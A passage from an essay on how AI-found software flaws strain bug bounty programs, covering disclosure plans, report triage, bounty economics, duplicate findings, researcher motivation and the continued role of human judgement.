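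*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for getting AI-found flaws fixed. OpenAI drew the plan from PHP, a widely used programming language, and it lets a project's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. This is a good rule because maintainers usually know who depends on their software, but it doesn't give them more time to fix the flaws. A laboratory that uses AI to find 100 flaws should also use it to draft and test the repairs, or pay someone to help.

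More real reports can also leave a project less safe in the short run. If volunteers handle reports in the order they arrive, a critical flaw at number 90 waits 18 weeks behind many trivial ones. Sorting by severity fixes this only if senders rate their reports honestly, but people who hope for a payout tend to call everything critical.

### Whether the work is still worth doing

Cheap searches don't necessarily make bounty work more profitable. If each attempt costs $3,000 in AI and a success earns $6,500, researchers must succeed about 46% of the time to cover the AI bill, before they pay themselves. With a $30,000 reward, 10% is enough. A criminal who expects to make $1 million from the same flaw can fail more than 99% of the time and still cover the bill. So lower search costs don't remove the advantage attackers get from a bigger prize.

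The cost also changes who can take part. A hobbyist who makes less than $1,000 a year from bounties is unlikely to risk $3,000 on one target, while a startup with investors can afford to. Companies could offset this by giving promising newcomers free use of their models, as Anthropic does in its jailbreak bounty.

Duplicates may be an even bigger problem. If 50 teams use the same new model to search the same product on the day the model is released, many of them will find the same flaws. With one $6,500 bounty and equal chances, each team can expect $130 on average. Some would give up, and the rest would have to be very fast or look somewhere the others had not thought of. Paying only the first finder might then discourage the searches companies want.

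Income is only part of the appeal. Researchers surveyed by Akgul and colleagues also valued learning and enjoyment highly, but that study began in 2019, before AI could do most of the searching. Petra likes puzzles, and if a model solves one in ten minutes, all she has left to do is fill in the form. She might enjoy directing several AI agents at once, or learn more from a model's explanation than from a week of failed attempts. But some people will probably lose interest. Others will carry on for fun, as people still play chess although computers play it better, but the public gains little when someone finds a flaw that a model has already reported.

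Learning to find flaws without AI also matters for a more practical reason, which is that someone who has never done it may not notice when a model reports a flaw that doesn't exist. Some people who send worthless reports are probably sincere, and publicly shaming them will mainly teach them to stay away. If experienced researchers all learned by doing the easy searches that AI now does, companies may also struggle in ten years to find people who can check the hard ones.

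Security firms say they will still need people. TrustedSec, a consultancy that plans to use OpenAI's models in its penetration tests and red-teaming, promises to keep "practitioner judgment central", but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells those practitioners' time. The Hacktron case is better evidence. The researchers chose to attack a neglected forum instead of ChatGPT, realised that employees' logins connected it to more valuable systems, and decided when to stop and whom to tell. People were responsible for all of those decisions, though Claude may have helped with some of them.

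It is unclear how long such judgement will stay scarce. On June 23, getting past the forum's last protection seemed to require a great deal of expert work, but a new model did it quickly the next day. Models could also learn to choose promising targets. Deciding what counts as harm seems more likely to remain a human task, because people disagree about it and companies have to answer to them for the result.

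Testing for biased career advice would once have taken Petra weeks, because she would have had to write the paired questions, submit them and compare the answers herself. An AI agent could do most of that overnight for a few dollars. She would still have to check that the comparison was fair and persuade the company that it was responsible for the difference. But the lack of a bounty matters less when the search takes so little of her time and money.
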